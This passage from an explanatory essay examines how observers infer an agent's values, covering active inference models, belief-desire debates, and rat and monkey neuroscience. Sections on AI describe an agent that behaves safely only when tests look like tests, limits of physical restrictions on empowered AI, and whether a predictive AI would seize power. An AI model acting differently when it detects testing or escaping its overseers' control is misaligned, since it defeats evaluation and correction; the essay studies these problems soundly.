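| Mild taste, closely followed | 50 : 50 | 1 | 73 : 27 |
| Pure habit | 73 : 27 | any | 50 : 50 |

Swapping the two businesses would again expose the habit, at least until Ana formed a new one, but the other two settings would still predict the same behaviour as each other.

The observer needs to see Ana choose between options that offer different amounts of information to separate her taste from her precision. Suppose two routes lead to the same lunch, but one passes a noticeboard with the answer to a question whose two possible answers she thinks equally likely. The model then predicts odds of 2 to 1 for the noticeboard route if her precision is 1, and about 1.2 to 1 if it is 0.25, whatever she likes to eat. This works only if she values information exactly as the formula assumes. If she is incurious, the observer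 will underestimate her precision and so overestimate her taste for the café.

*Active Inference with Reusable State-Dependent Value Profiles* (2025) reports that researchers did recover the parameters of a richer model of this kind from simulated behaviour. They searched only a fixed grid of possible values, so the paper describes the result as strong evidence within that grid, not as proof that the parameters are identifiable in general.

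Precision can also apply to the senses. *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, 2026) simulates an animal that forages on a small grid and dies if it runs too low on food, water or oxygen. When a need becomes urgent, the animal can either sense that need more accurately or want its relief more strongly. In the "sensing" version, signals about the most urgent need were correct 90% of the time and signals about the other two 52.5% of the time, compared with 65% for all three in the baseline. In the "wanting" version, the prior preference for food or water rose with hunger or thirst.

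On the first eleven maps, the baseline animal survived for 56% of an episode on average. Better sensing raised this to 83%, stronger wanting to 67%, and both together to 94%. The effect of wanting alone was too uncertain to distinguish from zero on these maps, but both changes helped when averaged over 72 further maps. Grimbly and colleagues conclude that an animal's survival does not reveal which mechanism it uses, and they suggest measuring other things as well. On the first maps, better sensing mainly made the animal more certain about its own body, while stronger wanting kept its most endangered need further from the lethal limit. They did not prove that the two mechanisms can produce identical behaviour, so a detailed enough record of the animal's movements might still distinguish them.

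Even with perfect estimates of all these parameters, we would still have to judge which of them represent Ana's values. Schwartenbeck and Friston write that under this approach "the only things one can infer about a subject are their prior beliefs". If Ana eats the doughnut, a modeller can attribute that to her prior preference, a habit, low precision or a false belief about the café, but the model has no category for a mistake as such. Treating *C* as what she values, and habit and low precision as obstacles to it, is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be unavoidable. This assumption is fairly natural, but a person might well care about keeping up a habit, such as Sunday lunch with a parent.

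### Phenotyping AI systems

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, propose using the same method on AI systems. They want to measure how much agency a system has, and they require that its actions come from something like beliefs and desires, follow sensibly from its model of the world, and allow an observer to trace them to their causes. Their measure is *empowerment*, which is how much information an agent's choice of action can carry about what it will observe next. In a simplified T-maze, the agent starts with 1 bit, because it has three actions but going left and going right look the same in advance. If it enters an arm, its empowerment falls to 0, because nothing it does will change what it sees. If it visits the cue, its empowerment rises to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, because all three actions now have different predictable results.

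Wilson and colleagues infer that the more empowered a system is, the more its overseers must rely on shaping its prior preferences, because physical restrictions will stop working. The maze is weak support for this, since the researchers wrote the agent's beliefs by hand and did not estimate the preferences of any existing AI system. Their empowerment measure also deliberately excludes preferences, so an agent that preferred the shock and one that preferred the cheese would have the same empowerment after visiting the cue. To phenotype a language model's values, a researcher would first need to decide what its hidden states and observations are. A researcher who did not build the task into the system also could not take *A* and *B* directly from the instructions.

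### Which preferences the model allows

*The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022) explains that a modeller can attach the prior preference to observations, hidden states or rewards. These options are not interchangeable. Suppose Ana has a poor home health test that reads "good" 60% of the time when she is healthy and 40% of the time when she is ill. A modeller can directly give her a prior preference of 0.8 for a good reading, but can't derive it from a preference over her health, because even a preference of 1 for being healthy implies only 0.6 for a good reading.

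*Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, by Champion, Bowman and colleagues, uses the same numbers to show that she sometimes cannot. If her preferences about readings have to fit with preferences about her health, then some preferred probability of being healthy must produce good readings 80% of the time. The only solution is 2 for being healthy and −1 for being ill, which are not valid probabilities. She would see a good reading 60% of the time if she were healthy and 40% if she were ill, so her prior preference for a good reading must lie between 0.4 and 0.6.

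The restriction disappears if the test is always right or if the model contains only one kind of preference, so programs that use one kind work without trouble. But an observer who has estimated Ana's preferences about readings cannot always translate them into preferences about her health. The two call for different help, because someone who cared only about the readings would be happy with a broken test that always gave a "good" reading.

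The sharpness of the prior preference also matters. In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) trained agents to cross a three-by-three grid between opposite corners in four moves. Agents with a *hard* goal had nearly all their prior preference on the final square, while those with a *soft* goal had it spread over several squares, with more on those nearer the final one. Some agents also had *goal shaping*, a separate prior preference for each step, which together marked out a route.

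All ten agents with hard goals and shaping reached the corner in every episode from the eighth onwards, but they kept to one route. Agents without shaping made more mistakes and eventually found all six routes. Among these, agents with soft goals reached the goal 15% of the time and those with hard goals 14.2%, a difference small enough to be chance.

Torresan and colleagues also noticed that agents without shaping sometimes gave failing plans better scores than successful ones, because risk measures the mismatch between the outcomes an agent predicts and those it prefers. Suppose an agent puts 92% of its prior preference on the goal and 1% on each of the other eight squares. If it is certain of landing on a wrong square, the risk is ln 100, or 4.6. If it thinks all nine squares are equally likely, the risk is only 1.9. A familiar four-step route to the goal crosses three wrong squares first,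 so its risks add up to about 13.9, while four steps with that same uncertainty add up to about 7.6. The agent's other calculations partly make up for this, but an observer who saw it wander off could easily conclude that it did not much want to reach the goal.

According to Torresan and colleagues, specifying a prior preference amounts to designing a reward function. An observer instead has to infer the preference from the agent's behaviour. *Prior Preference Learning from Experts* (Shin, Kim and Hwang, 2021) presents learning a prior preference from demonstrations as a form of inverse reinforcement learning.

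### Does the principle locate values?

People keep returning to some states they hate. This is a problem for supporters of the free energy principle, who sometimes suggest that it explains where preferences come from. On their account, a living thing prefers the characteristic states it keeps returning to, such as a body temperature of 37 degrees. But a man with chronic migraine may be in pain on most days of his adult life, so a description of his characteristic states has to give migraine a high probability, even though nobody would conclude that he values it.

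The decision models avoid this objection because they keep what the agent prefers separate from what it expects. Champion and colleagues insist on this separation and criticise earlier work for blurring it. The man's model can predict a migraine tomorrow while his prior preference gives it almost no probability. But the preference then does not come from the principle. In *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning*, Friston, Parr and colleagues (2025) call the principle a "somewhat tautological description" of systems that maintain themselves, and say it becomes useful when a modeller specifies the preferred states.

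*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) proves that whenever something regulates its surroundings well, an observer can interpret it as having a model of them. To do so, the observer must choose where the agent ends and its surroundings begin, what the agent is trying to do, and how. None of these seems to be a property of the system alone. *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) warns against overlooking the observer's role and assuming that the system literally carries out the inferences in the observer's description.

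Like the utility function of a consistent shopper, free energy may describe a system's behaviour without existing inside it. A particular decision model with a particular *C* is more specific. It predicts that Ana will let the app choose her lunch, so her behaviour can support or contradict it. In a program written as an active inference agent, *C* is a list of numbers that anyone with access can read. Neuroscience would have to establish whether Ana's brain holds anything comparable, and the free energy principle is compatible with either answer.

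### Would a predictive machine share human values?

William Ratoff argues that future AI systems with general intelligence will probably have minds that work by predictive processing, because engineers will choose to build them that way, or because it is the easiest or the only way to succeed. He also argues that such systems will come to share human moral motives, such as valuing humanity for its own sake, whatever motives they start with. As Beren Millidge reconstructs the reasoning, a predictive agent learns and acts to reduce its prediction errors. Most of the human behaviour it learns from is fairly moral and contains no successful attempt to take over the world, so on this view an agent that acts as it has learned to expect will behave decently too.

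Millidge accepts much of this for an agent that does nothing but predict human behaviour and act accordingly. Such an agent might notice a way to seize power but would not take it, because people rarely do. However, it would also act like an average person, which does not require a superintelligent machine. Developers want systems that do things people cannot, so they will give those systems other goals.

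Predictive processing does not rule out agents with terrible goals. Millidge's main objection is that the theory does not specify which two things a prediction error compares. If the error is between what the agent senses and what it has learned to expect, the agent imitates its data. If it is between the present state of the world and a desired state that someone has fixed in advance, the agent pursues that state, which can be anything. This seems right, because any bounded utility function over observations, however terrible, can be written as a prior preference distribution. A flatter distribution would make an agent with terrible goals gamble more, but it would not improve the goals.

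How companies build language models also fits Millidge's expectation. As Levine describes it, the first stage of training produces a system that predicts human text, and developers then train it further to follow instructions, satisfy people's preferences and solve mathematics and programming problems.

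## Whether a prediction can do the work of a desire

One of the five explanations of Ana's lunch was that her brain predicted a doughnut and she acted to make the prediction true. Most philosophers of action would say that this leaves out her desire. On the *Humean* view, an action needs both a belief and a desire. Ana's belief that the shop sells doughnuts would not make her go in unless she also wanted one, and no further belief can replace that desire. "Desire" is used broadly here, as Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024) use it in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, for any attitude in favour of something, from a craving to the judgement that an act is admirable.

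Philosophers often distinguish beliefs from desires by their *direction of fit*, which is whether the mental state is meant to fit the world or the world is meant to fit the mental state. If Ana believes the café is open and finds it closed, her belief is at fault and she should change it. If she wants it to be open and finds it closed, her desire is not at fault, and she would open the café if she could.

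Some supporters of predictive processing deny that a mind needs desires as a kind of state separate from beliefs. Clark (2020), in *Beyond desire?*, describes desires as webs of prior beliefs, some of which bring about actions. *Controlled Optimism* (Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, 2020) holds that what we call a goal or a desire is at bottom the same kind of state as a belief. Direction of fit then depends on precision. When a prediction turns out wrong, the agent revises it if its precision is low, but keeps it and changes the world instead if its precision is high. A hungry person predicts a full stomach, and the prediction error lasts until they eat. Some precise predictions are innate, and people acquire others through repetition or from their parents and friends. Hunger strikers can refuse food because an expectation tied to their cause temporarily has more precision than the expectation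 of a full stomach.

If this is right, an observer who wants to know what Ana values should look for her firmest predictions.

### Why leave a dark room?

An agent that only wanted to avoid prediction errors could apparently find a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing there would surprise it. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) discussed this *dark-room problem* as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. *The Problems with Prediction* treats it as several related worries about prediction-driven action.

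Van de Cruys and colleagues answer that agents make *optimistic predictions*. An agent that firmly predicts healthy blood sugar will find the dark room more and more surprising as it gets hungrier, until it leaves to eat.

Sun and Firestone (2020), in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, respond by adding a drip with the right nutrients and a thermostat to the room, so that all the agent's predictions about its body come true. Few people would stay even then. A supporter can add optimistic predictions about friends and hikes, but Sun and Firestone ask what makes these predictions optimistic. To be optimistic is roughly to predict that what you want will happen. An ascetic, who does not want a feast, might optimistically predict a day of solitary meditation. The list of optimistic predictions would then just be a list of the agent's desires.

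Van de Cruys and colleagues make a similar complaint about desires. Saying that people give to charity because they want to act charitably explains very little, whereas a predictive account could at least describe how someone came to expect this of themselves. That is a fair criticism of lazy explanations, but an observer still has to work out whether a firm prediction comes from a goal or merely from a habit, because repetition makes a prediction precise whether or not the person welcomes the result.

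Curiosity is another proposed solution to the dark room problem. In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) argue that an agent trying to minimise error in the long run has to learn about its surroundings, even if exploring them brings more surprises at first. Expected free energy accounts for this learning as information gain. Sun and Firestone ask how long the long run is. A terminally ill patient who finally takes an exciting trip will have little time to use what they learn, and someone who rereads a favourite poem may learn almost nothing. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain poetry reading in detail, but they defend the free energy principle as a framework that helps researchers generate testable models.

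A simulation in *Active inference: demystified and compared* (Sajid, Ball and colleagues, 2021) illustrates how much of an agent's behaviour curiosity can explain. The agent moves around a frozen lake of nine squares. One of two squares holds a Frisbee and the other a hole, and the agent scores 100 for reaching the Frisbee. When the Frisbee stayed in the same place, an agent with a prior preference for a positive score averaged 99.9. An agent with no preferences averaged 50, because visiting either square reveals what is on the other, so the hole is as informative as the Frisbee. Sajid and colleagues add that this agent's behaviour would lose its purpose once there was little left to learn. So curiosity can get an agent out of a dark room, but it does not explain why the agent prefers one destination to another after it has explored them all.

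### Firm enough to act on, loose enough to revise

Colin Klein's *A Humean challenge to predictive coding* (2021) raises a dilemma about how predictions change. Suppose a woman drinks because she predicts "when I am thirsty, I drink water". This prediction has to resist contrary evidence. Otherwise, after a long walk without water, she might conclude that she is someone who stays thirsty, and stop looking for a tap. But if she learns that the water is contaminated, she ought to stop acting on the prediction. The prediction must therefore be almost impossible to revise if it is to explain her actions, but open to revision if it is to explain how her values change.

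She could add an exception for contaminated water. But as Junker and colleagues explain, she would also need exceptions for a vast number of other circumstances. Just 20 conditions that can each be true or false produce more than a million combinations. A Humean can explain more briefly that she updates her beliefs about the water and lowers her desire to drink it.

Van de Cruys and colleagues reply that few goals are absolute and that their precision changes with experience. A child who sees herself as brilliant at mathematics may find out that she is not and revise that prediction, which then becomes less like a goal and more like an ordinary belief. They add that an agent's model includes expectations about when to revise a prediction and when to act on it.

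This works well for the child, because her poor results are evidence against her prediction. It works less well for the woman with the contaminated water, because contamination is evidence that she will refuse to drink only if her model already predicts that she avoids things that make her ill. A general prediction that she will stay healthy could replace a long list of exceptions, but it could conflict with her predictions that she will quench her thirst or be polite to her host. She would then have to weigh these predictions against one another, and the weights would look very much like strengths of desire.

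### Precision as a shared budget

Predictive accounts of movement hold that when someone reaches for a mug, the brain predicts the sensations of a hand already at the mug, and reflexes then move the arm until the prediction comes true. In *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, Yon, Heyes and Press (2020) object that a single state cannot both drive the movement and keep track of it.

A simple model shows why. Let *m* be the predicted position of the hand, with precision *p*, and let *x* be the sensed position, with precision *s*. The brain's estimate of where the hand is will be

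(*pm* + *sx*) / (*p* + *s*).

Suppose the hand is at 0 centimetres and the mug is at 30. If *p* is 9 and *s* is 1, the estimate is 27 centimetres before the hand has moved. If someone then knocks the arm 5 centimetres sideways, the estimate of its sideways position changes by only half a centimetre. Yon and colleagues call precision "zero-sum" in these models, because giving more weight to the prediction means giving less to the senses. Yet people can monitor their reach and correct it when something disturbs it. An agent with a separate desire would not have this difficulty, because it could know that its hand is at 0, want it at 30 and act on the difference.

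Van de Cruys and colleagues emphasise that predictions about the body's own position are especially able to start movements. A defender could therefore suggest that the brain gives less weight only to sensations from the arm, while the eyes keep tracking the hand accurately. But then the brain would have one state that tracks the hand's real position and another that the hand has to move to match. Yon and colleagues accept that some levels of the brain may not distinguish beliefs from desires, and deny only that this is true of every level.

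### Expecting what you dread

In December 2024, Byrnes updated *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* with a short objection that people can want something without expecting it, or expect it without wanting it. Sun and Firestone had already described an example of the second case. Someone going out for the evening knows from experience that they will probably drink too much, so they take less cash and ask their friends to keep an eye on them. If predictions worked as desires, this one should make them drink more, and their friends, who now predict it too, should encourage them.

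Ana does something similar when she takes a detour because she expects to give in at the doughnut shop.

Sun and Firestone consider two ways to defend the predictive account. One is that people do not know what they really predict, but this would make them implausibly ignorant of their own minds. The other is that the prediction has two parts, such as "I will drink too much or I will find a way to prevent it". This does not cover people who do nothing about what they dread. Someone who expects a stock-market crash, for example, usually tries neither to cause it nor to prevent it.

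The drinker is quite sure they will get drunk. A defender might still say that the prediction of staying sober has more precision than the prediction of getting drunk, but then precision no longer measures how confident the drinker is, and seems to measure how much they care about staying sober.

Byrnes also argues that correcting a model and choosing an action need different learning methods. If Ana expects the café to be open and finds it closed, she knows at once what she should have predicted. If she eats a doughnut for lunch, nothing she observes shows what she should have chosen, so she has to try different lunches and compare the results. *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* accepts that the brain may use two methods, but argues that researchers should also study the larger process they form together, because perception exists to guide action.

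Both descriptions can be useful, but active inference uses variational free energy to correct beliefs and expected free energy to choose plans. Ana's prior preference appears only in expected free energy, so an observer trying to infer that preference has good reason to distinguish the two quantities.

Klein raised another practical worry in *Predictive Processing* (2020), about how much information an error signal carries. If you open your front door and see an elephant, and your brain learns only that its prediction was wrong, it may need many more guesses to arrive at "elephant". If the error signal specifies the whole difference between the prediction and the scene, the brain could have sent a description of the elephant instead. Klein accepts that error signals work well for some tasks, such as controlling movements. But when a lion is approaching, an agent does not have time for many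 rounds of guessing.

### Wanting without liking

People with addictions may feel a strong compulsion to take a drug that they do not expect to enjoy. Neuroscientists call the pull towards the drug *wanting* and the pleasure of taking it *liking*. The two usually go together, but Yon and colleagues cite research by Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge indicating that different mechanisms produce them.

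Suppose someone works all day to buy a drug, knowing that it will no longer give them any pleasure. Their effort shows how strongly they want the drug but not, in this case, how much they like it. An observer who judged only by their effort would wrongly conclude that they enjoy the drug a great deal.

The split between wanting and liking counts against a theory that explains drug-taking by a single prediction of a pleasant result, but not against every predictive theory. Yon and colleagues themselves describe liking as an expectation about pleasure and wanting as an expectation about one's future actions, so a supporter of predictive theories could treat them as two separate predictions. Yon and colleagues also mention people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who feel strong urges to do things that they believe will have no effect. These people may expect to perform the action without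 expecting it to achieve anything.

### Optimistic priors and separate preferences

According to Junker and colleagues, both critics and supporters have treated two theories as one. In the *optimistic* theory, an agent acts only because it stubbornly expects good outcomes. In the *preference* theory, which goes back to a 2015 paper by Friston and others, the agent compares plans by their expected free energy. Its beliefs about the world are in *A* and *B*, and its prior preference is in *C*.

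Junker and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that prefers seeing red to seeing blue. As it explores a world where everything is blue, it learns to expect blue everywhere, but it still prefers red. The agent can therefore believe one thing and want another, as the Humean view requires.

An agent with only one set of probabilities cannot keep a desire while learning that the world doesn't satisfy it. Suppose it starts as if it had already seen red nine times and blue once, so it gives red a probability of 0.9. After 90 sightings of blue, the probability falls to 0.09, and the agent has lost its desire along with its false expectation. If we instead start it with 9,000 imaginary sightings of red and 1,000 of blue, it still gives red a probability of 0.89 after the same 90 sightings, so it keeps its desire but remains badly wrong about the world.

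| Agent, after 90 sightings of blue | Expects red | Prefers red |
|---|---|---|
| One set of probabilities, easily revised | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| One set of probabilities, stubborn | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Separate beliefs and preferences | 0.09 | 0.90 |

Supporters of active inference often describe the prior preference as a belief too. In their 2022 textbook, Parr, Pezzulo and Friston write that a preference for a course of action becomes a belief about what the agent will do and encounter. Junker and colleagues reply that "belief" is a technical term in this field for any probability distribution. Whether such a distribution works as a belief or a desire depends on how the agent uses it. The agent measures its plans against *C* and does not change *C* when it sees more blue, so *C* works as a desire.

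This seems right to me, and it answers Byrnes's objection about wanting without expecting, at least for the preference theory. But the theory then no longer explains the whole mind with one kind of state. It begins to resemble reinforcement learning, which also separates what an agent values from what it believes.

### Learning to like whatever happens

Storing preferences separately from beliefs is not enough if the agent revises both in the same way. Sajid and colleagues also studied agents that start without preferences and learn them by counting what they observe, so the more often an outcome occurs, the more they prefer it.

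Suppose an agent on the frozen lake starts with a count of 1 each for the Frisbee and the hole, and we ignore everything else it observes. In its first eight attempts, it finds the Frisbee twice and falls into the hole six times. Its prior preference is then 3/10 for the Frisbee and 7/10 for the hole, so it will start to look for the hole. Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that their agents can become "hole-seeking" in this way, and by the same rule a man who has a migraine on most days would learn to prefer migraines.

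Junker and colleagues imagine such an agent in an Italian village with one restaurant. It orders dishes at random and keeps a tally. By chance it orders spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, so it begins to favour spaghetti, which raises that dish's count further. Eventually it eats spaghetti every night and concludes that it enjoys spaghetti. Real diners can often tell from one bite whether they like a dish, and they may get tired of a favourite. People also do not have to learn from repetition that they dislike pain.

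Van de Cruys and colleagues say that people often infer their values from their own actions and decisions. After a year of eating doughnuts, Ana might well decide that she is a doughnut person. She could be right, but if most of those doughnuts were lapses, she would have mistaken her lapses for evidence of her tastes.

Counting is safer when it doesn't change what the agent prefers. In *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, the agent has a fixed preference for certain observations and counts how often each state produces them. Experience changes *A*, the agent's beliefs about what it will observe in each state, but not *C*, its preferences. An agent on the lake would learn where to find the Frisbee without coming to prefer the hole. Torresan and colleagues report that modellers often use the environment's reward signal as the preferred observation. This keeps the agent's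 preferences separate from its expectations, but it takes the preference for reward as given. Junker and colleagues think a full account of how agents acquire preferences will probably need a learning rule other than Bayesian updating.

### Can both descriptions be true?

Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022) argue in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology* that active inference is compatible with everyday talk of beliefs and desires. They distinguish models of movement, which don't need to contain a desire, from models of decisions, which contain terms for what the agent wants and how strongly, even though the equations don't use the word "desire". On this view, a person's preference for a doughnut can explain why she chose it, while predictions about her arm explain how she picks it up.

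Smith and colleagues also simulated agents that leave a dark room for different reasons. The model distinguishes a drive to seek information from a drive to seek reward, whereas in everyday language we might say only that both agents wanted to leave. An observer could try to tell the two drives apart by letting the agent explore everything outside and then putting it back in the room. An agent that was only curious would have no reason to go out again, but one that liked the light would leave.

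Not everyone accepts this conclusion. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, favour a reply based on the idea that the brain prioritises certain predictions. *Born to Act* rejects the division between belief and desire. It defines desire as an inference that begins with the agent's general emotional state and ends with the precision of particular plans. By this definition, people with disorders of motivation, such as obsessive-compulsive disorder, subjectively desire their condition despite the suffering it causes. Anyone who used the definition to decide how to help them would need a further reason not to satisfy that desire.

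### Telling a preference from a forecast

If an agent keeps its preferences separate from its beliefs, one way for an observer to tell them apart is to change how often something happens and see which of the agent's internal quantities change with it. In a world where everything is blue, for example, the agent's expectation of red falls while its preference for red stays the same. This test fails for an agent that learns its preferences by counting how often things happen, because both quantities then change with the frequencies.

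If the agent has only predictions, the observer may mistake a pessimistic expectation for a wish. Suppose Ana has eaten a doughnut every weekday for months and is almost certain she will eat another tomorrow. An observer who treated her firmest predictions as desires would order one for her. A better test is to offer her an easy way to make the prediction false, such as a colleague who will walk to the café with her by another street. If she gladly accepts, the observer has reason to think she expected the doughnut without wanting it, or at least that she wanted something else more. The test doesn't work for predictions about things she can't control, such as a market crash or the weather.

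Even an observer who found a separate store of preferences would have to decide what kind of preferences it held. Someone who works all day for a drug that gives them no pleasure may have a strong preference for it in the part of the brain that drives this effort. Finding that preference would explain the effort but would not show that they valued the drug.

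## Looking for values inside brains and neural networks

An observer has most reason to look inside an agent when tests of its behaviour cannot settle what it is pursuing. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes two agents that have to cross a ten-by-ten grid without stepping in lava. Their developers test them on 1,000 layouts, each with a bridge surrounded by blue guardrails. One agent avoids lava everywhere. The other tries to take as few steps as possible and keeps to the safe path only when it sees plenty of guardrails. Both behave perfectly in all 1,000 tests. In ordinary use, half the layouts have no guardrails, and in those the second agent takes a short cut through the lava.

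More generally, if two agents with different objectives act alike in every situation that a finite test can produce, no score from that test can distinguish them. This theorem nearly restates its own assumption that such a pair exists. A second result is more informative. Let *I* be the information, in nats, that an agent's surroundings carry about whether it is being tested or used. The probability of any action can then differ between testing and use by at most √(2*I*). If *I* is 0.005, the difference is at most 0.1. If the surroundings fully reveal whether the agent is being tested, *I* is about 0.69 and the bound rules nothing out. Developers can therefore learn more from a test by making it look like ordinary use.

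Further testing could in principle expose the agent that walks through lava, but it would not help with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which applies even when the observer knows the whole policy. Santos-Grueiro thinks internal evidence might distinguish agents that behave alike, but adds that nobody has established which internal features indicate a robust objective and which indicate superficial rules that happened to work in the tests.

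### What the mechanism can rule out

Looking inside Ana's brain offers some hope of ruling out the absurd accounts of her, which treat her as a bare rule that turns situations into actions. On the indifferent account, for instance, she would do the same whatever she wanted. Her behaviour cannot refute this, but an experiment on her brain might. Suppose a neuroscientist finds a brain state that varies with how good each lunch seems to her. If the neuroscientist lowers it for doughnuts and she then walks past the shop, the indifferent account would be a poor description of how she works, even though it still fits everything she did before the experiment.

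Armstrong's reply depends on distinguishing three levels of knowledge about an agent. *Black-box* knowledge covers what the agent does in every situation. *White-box* knowledge also covers its algorithm, as if the observer had a program's source code with every name replaced by a random string. *Structured white-box* knowledge adds labels that identify which parts are the beliefs, the preferences and the process that selects actions. Someone with complete knowledge at one level still needs assumptions to reach the next. Armstrong thinks favouring simple theories works well for inferring an algorithm from behaviour, as it does elsewhere in science, but fails for inferring the labels from the algorithm.

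An observer studies a program in which two modules receive observations and pass their results to a third, which picks an action. The observer labels the first module "beliefs" and the second "preferences", but swapping the labels would leave the program's diagram unchanged. The observer could also shrink both modules to wires and call everything else the action selector. This gives the indifferent account again, which is simpler than a sensible labelling because it needs no boundaries between the modules. Expanding the "preferences" module to cover the whole program gives the greedy account.

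Armstrong would exclude such labellings by adding more of what people mean by words like "belief" and "preference". For example, preferences usually change more slowly than beliefs, and a sudden change in them often comes with a personal crisis. Each addition leaves fewer labellings, but the observer has to supply it. A few additions may be enough to isolate a person's preferences, or beliefs, preferences and biases may be so entangled in the brain that even a long list fails.

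One reader of Armstrong's proposal defended simplicity with the example of a hockey match. When the teams switch ends for the second period, a description that keeps a team's aim separate from its tactics needs only the aim changed, while one that mixes them has to change throughout. Separating out preferences might therefore make a description shorter. Armstrong agreed that this was worth investigating, but doubted that the division that shortens a description most would match what people call preferences. Another reader suggested that "preferences" might be something onlookers calculate about a machine rather than a part of the machine.

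An observer with access to an agent's internal mechanism still needs a normative assumption to infer its values, but a weaker one. The observer chooses labels for the parts of one machine, rather than choosing among all imaginable planners, and can test whether a part behaves as its label implies.

### Habits and goals in rats

Psychologists use a test of this kind, called *outcome devaluation*, to identify habits. A rat learns to press a lever for a certain food. The experimenter lets it eat that food until it has had enough, then returns it to the lever. The lever now delivers nothing, so the rat can't discover by tasting the food that it wants it less. If the rat presses less than it does after filling up on a different food, its pressing must depend on what it expects to get and how much it currently wants that. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* calls such an action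 goal-directed. A habit persists regardless of how much the animal currently wants the outcome.

Some experimenters give rats two levers that deliver different foods, which helps rule out tiredness or general fullness as the reason a rat presses one lever less. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, all three groups of rats, regardless of drug treatment, pressed the lever for the food they had just eaten less than the other lever.

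The amount of practice is an unreliable guide to whether an action has become a habit. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, the appearance of the lever marked the start of each trial. The 13 rats responded to devaluation after one session but rapidly became insensitive to it. Yet the rats in *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* worked for alcohol over at least 100 sessions and still pressed less if they had drunk alcohol beforehand. Ana's hundreds of visits to the doughnut shop therefore do not establish that she goes there from habit.

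An observer could find out by giving her a large plate of doughnuts at breakfast. If she still goes into the shop at lunchtime, and realises only at the counter that she doesn't want another, habit is a good explanation. If she walks past, she probably went in for the doughnut itself on other days. The observer still couldn't tell whether those visits were lapses, because a big enough breakfast would also satisfy a craving.

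### Value signals in monkeys

Researchers can apply the logic of devaluation tests to single neurons as well as to behaviour. In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, while monkeys chose between juices in varying amounts. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*, explain how to quantify an option's value to the chooser. If someone is indifferent between one scoop of chocolate ice cream and two scoops of vanilla, a scoop of chocolate is worth two scoops of vanilla to them. By this measure, some of the monkeys' neurons tracked the value of one of the juices offered, and others tracked the value of the juice the monkey chose. A third group tracked only which juice the monkey chose.

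The neurons that tracked value fired in the same way whether a juice was on the left or the right, and whichever way the monkey had to move its eyes to choose it. This counts against the idea that they were preparing a habitual movement. In a later study, the neurons that tracked the value of one juice also fired in the same way whichever juice was the alternative. Choices based on such a signal can't form a cycle in which the monkey prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Male monkeys also gave up some juice to look at pictures of females, and activity in the orbitofrontal cortex followed that trade-off too, so the signal isn't limited to the value of drinks.

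Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021), in *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, combined this approach with devaluation. At the start of one session, a monkey was indifferent between 0.6 millilitres of blackcurrant juice and a bundle of 0.1 millilitres of blackcurrant and 0.3 of grape. The 0.3 millilitres of grape was therefore worth 0.5 of blackcurrant to it. As the monkey drank, it tired of grape faster than of blackcurrant, and the bundle needed more and more blackcurrant to stay equally attractive.

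As the monkeys drank their fill, activity also changed in 82 of the 98 neurons that tracked the value of the chosen bundle. One neuron's peak response to the largest amount of grape juice fell by 75%, from 15.2 to 3.8 impulses a second, while its peak response for blackcurrant fell by only 29%. The amounts on offer had not changed, so the neuron was not simply registering the amount of juice.

A neuron can track value without influencing the choice. As Padoa-Schioppa explains in Bhandari (2020), *New insight into how brain neurons influence choices*, value signals can also guide learning, emotion and attention. To test whether these signals affected choices, his group passed small currents through the brain region where they occur. When a monkey saw two drinks together, a weak current made both more appealing, but one more than the other, which shifted its choices in a predictable direction.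 When it saw them one at a time, a stronger current during one drink's presentation made it more likely to choose the other.

In such an experiment, a current can change an animal's choices without changing what it wants. According to *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* (2020), the strong current disrupted both the calculation of values and the comparison between them, which made choices more erratic. In *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, weak stimulation disrupted only the comparison. So the best evidence that these neurons carry values is the predictable shift towards one drink.

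Results from rats are mixed. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, switched off the middle part of the orbitofrontal cortex and found no change in how rats chose between goods. They had found the same for the outer part in earlier work. The method did disrupt a different task that depends on the middle part, so it clearly had an effect. But Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, found that rats doing another task needed activity in part of the orbitofrontal cortex and in a deeper, connected region to make such choices. An observer should not assume that values sit in the same place in every species or every kind of decision.

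*Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* argues that researchers can use these recordings to answer the objection that explaining choices by values inferred from those choices is circular. Once they have found neurons whose activity reliably matches the inferred values, they can use that activity as a separate measure of value.

This is a gain, but the method is still partly circular, because researchers use choices to find the neurons. Suppose they calibrated a similar measure for Ana using her choices at the shop door on a hundred lunchtimes. If she lapsed on most of those visits, the measure would accurately track the strength of her craving, and the researchers would call it her value for doughnuts. The firing rates also need interpretation, because Padoa-Schioppa and Cai report that neurons adapt to the range of values on offer, so the same rate can represent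 a small value in one setting and a large one in another.

### Neurons in a dish

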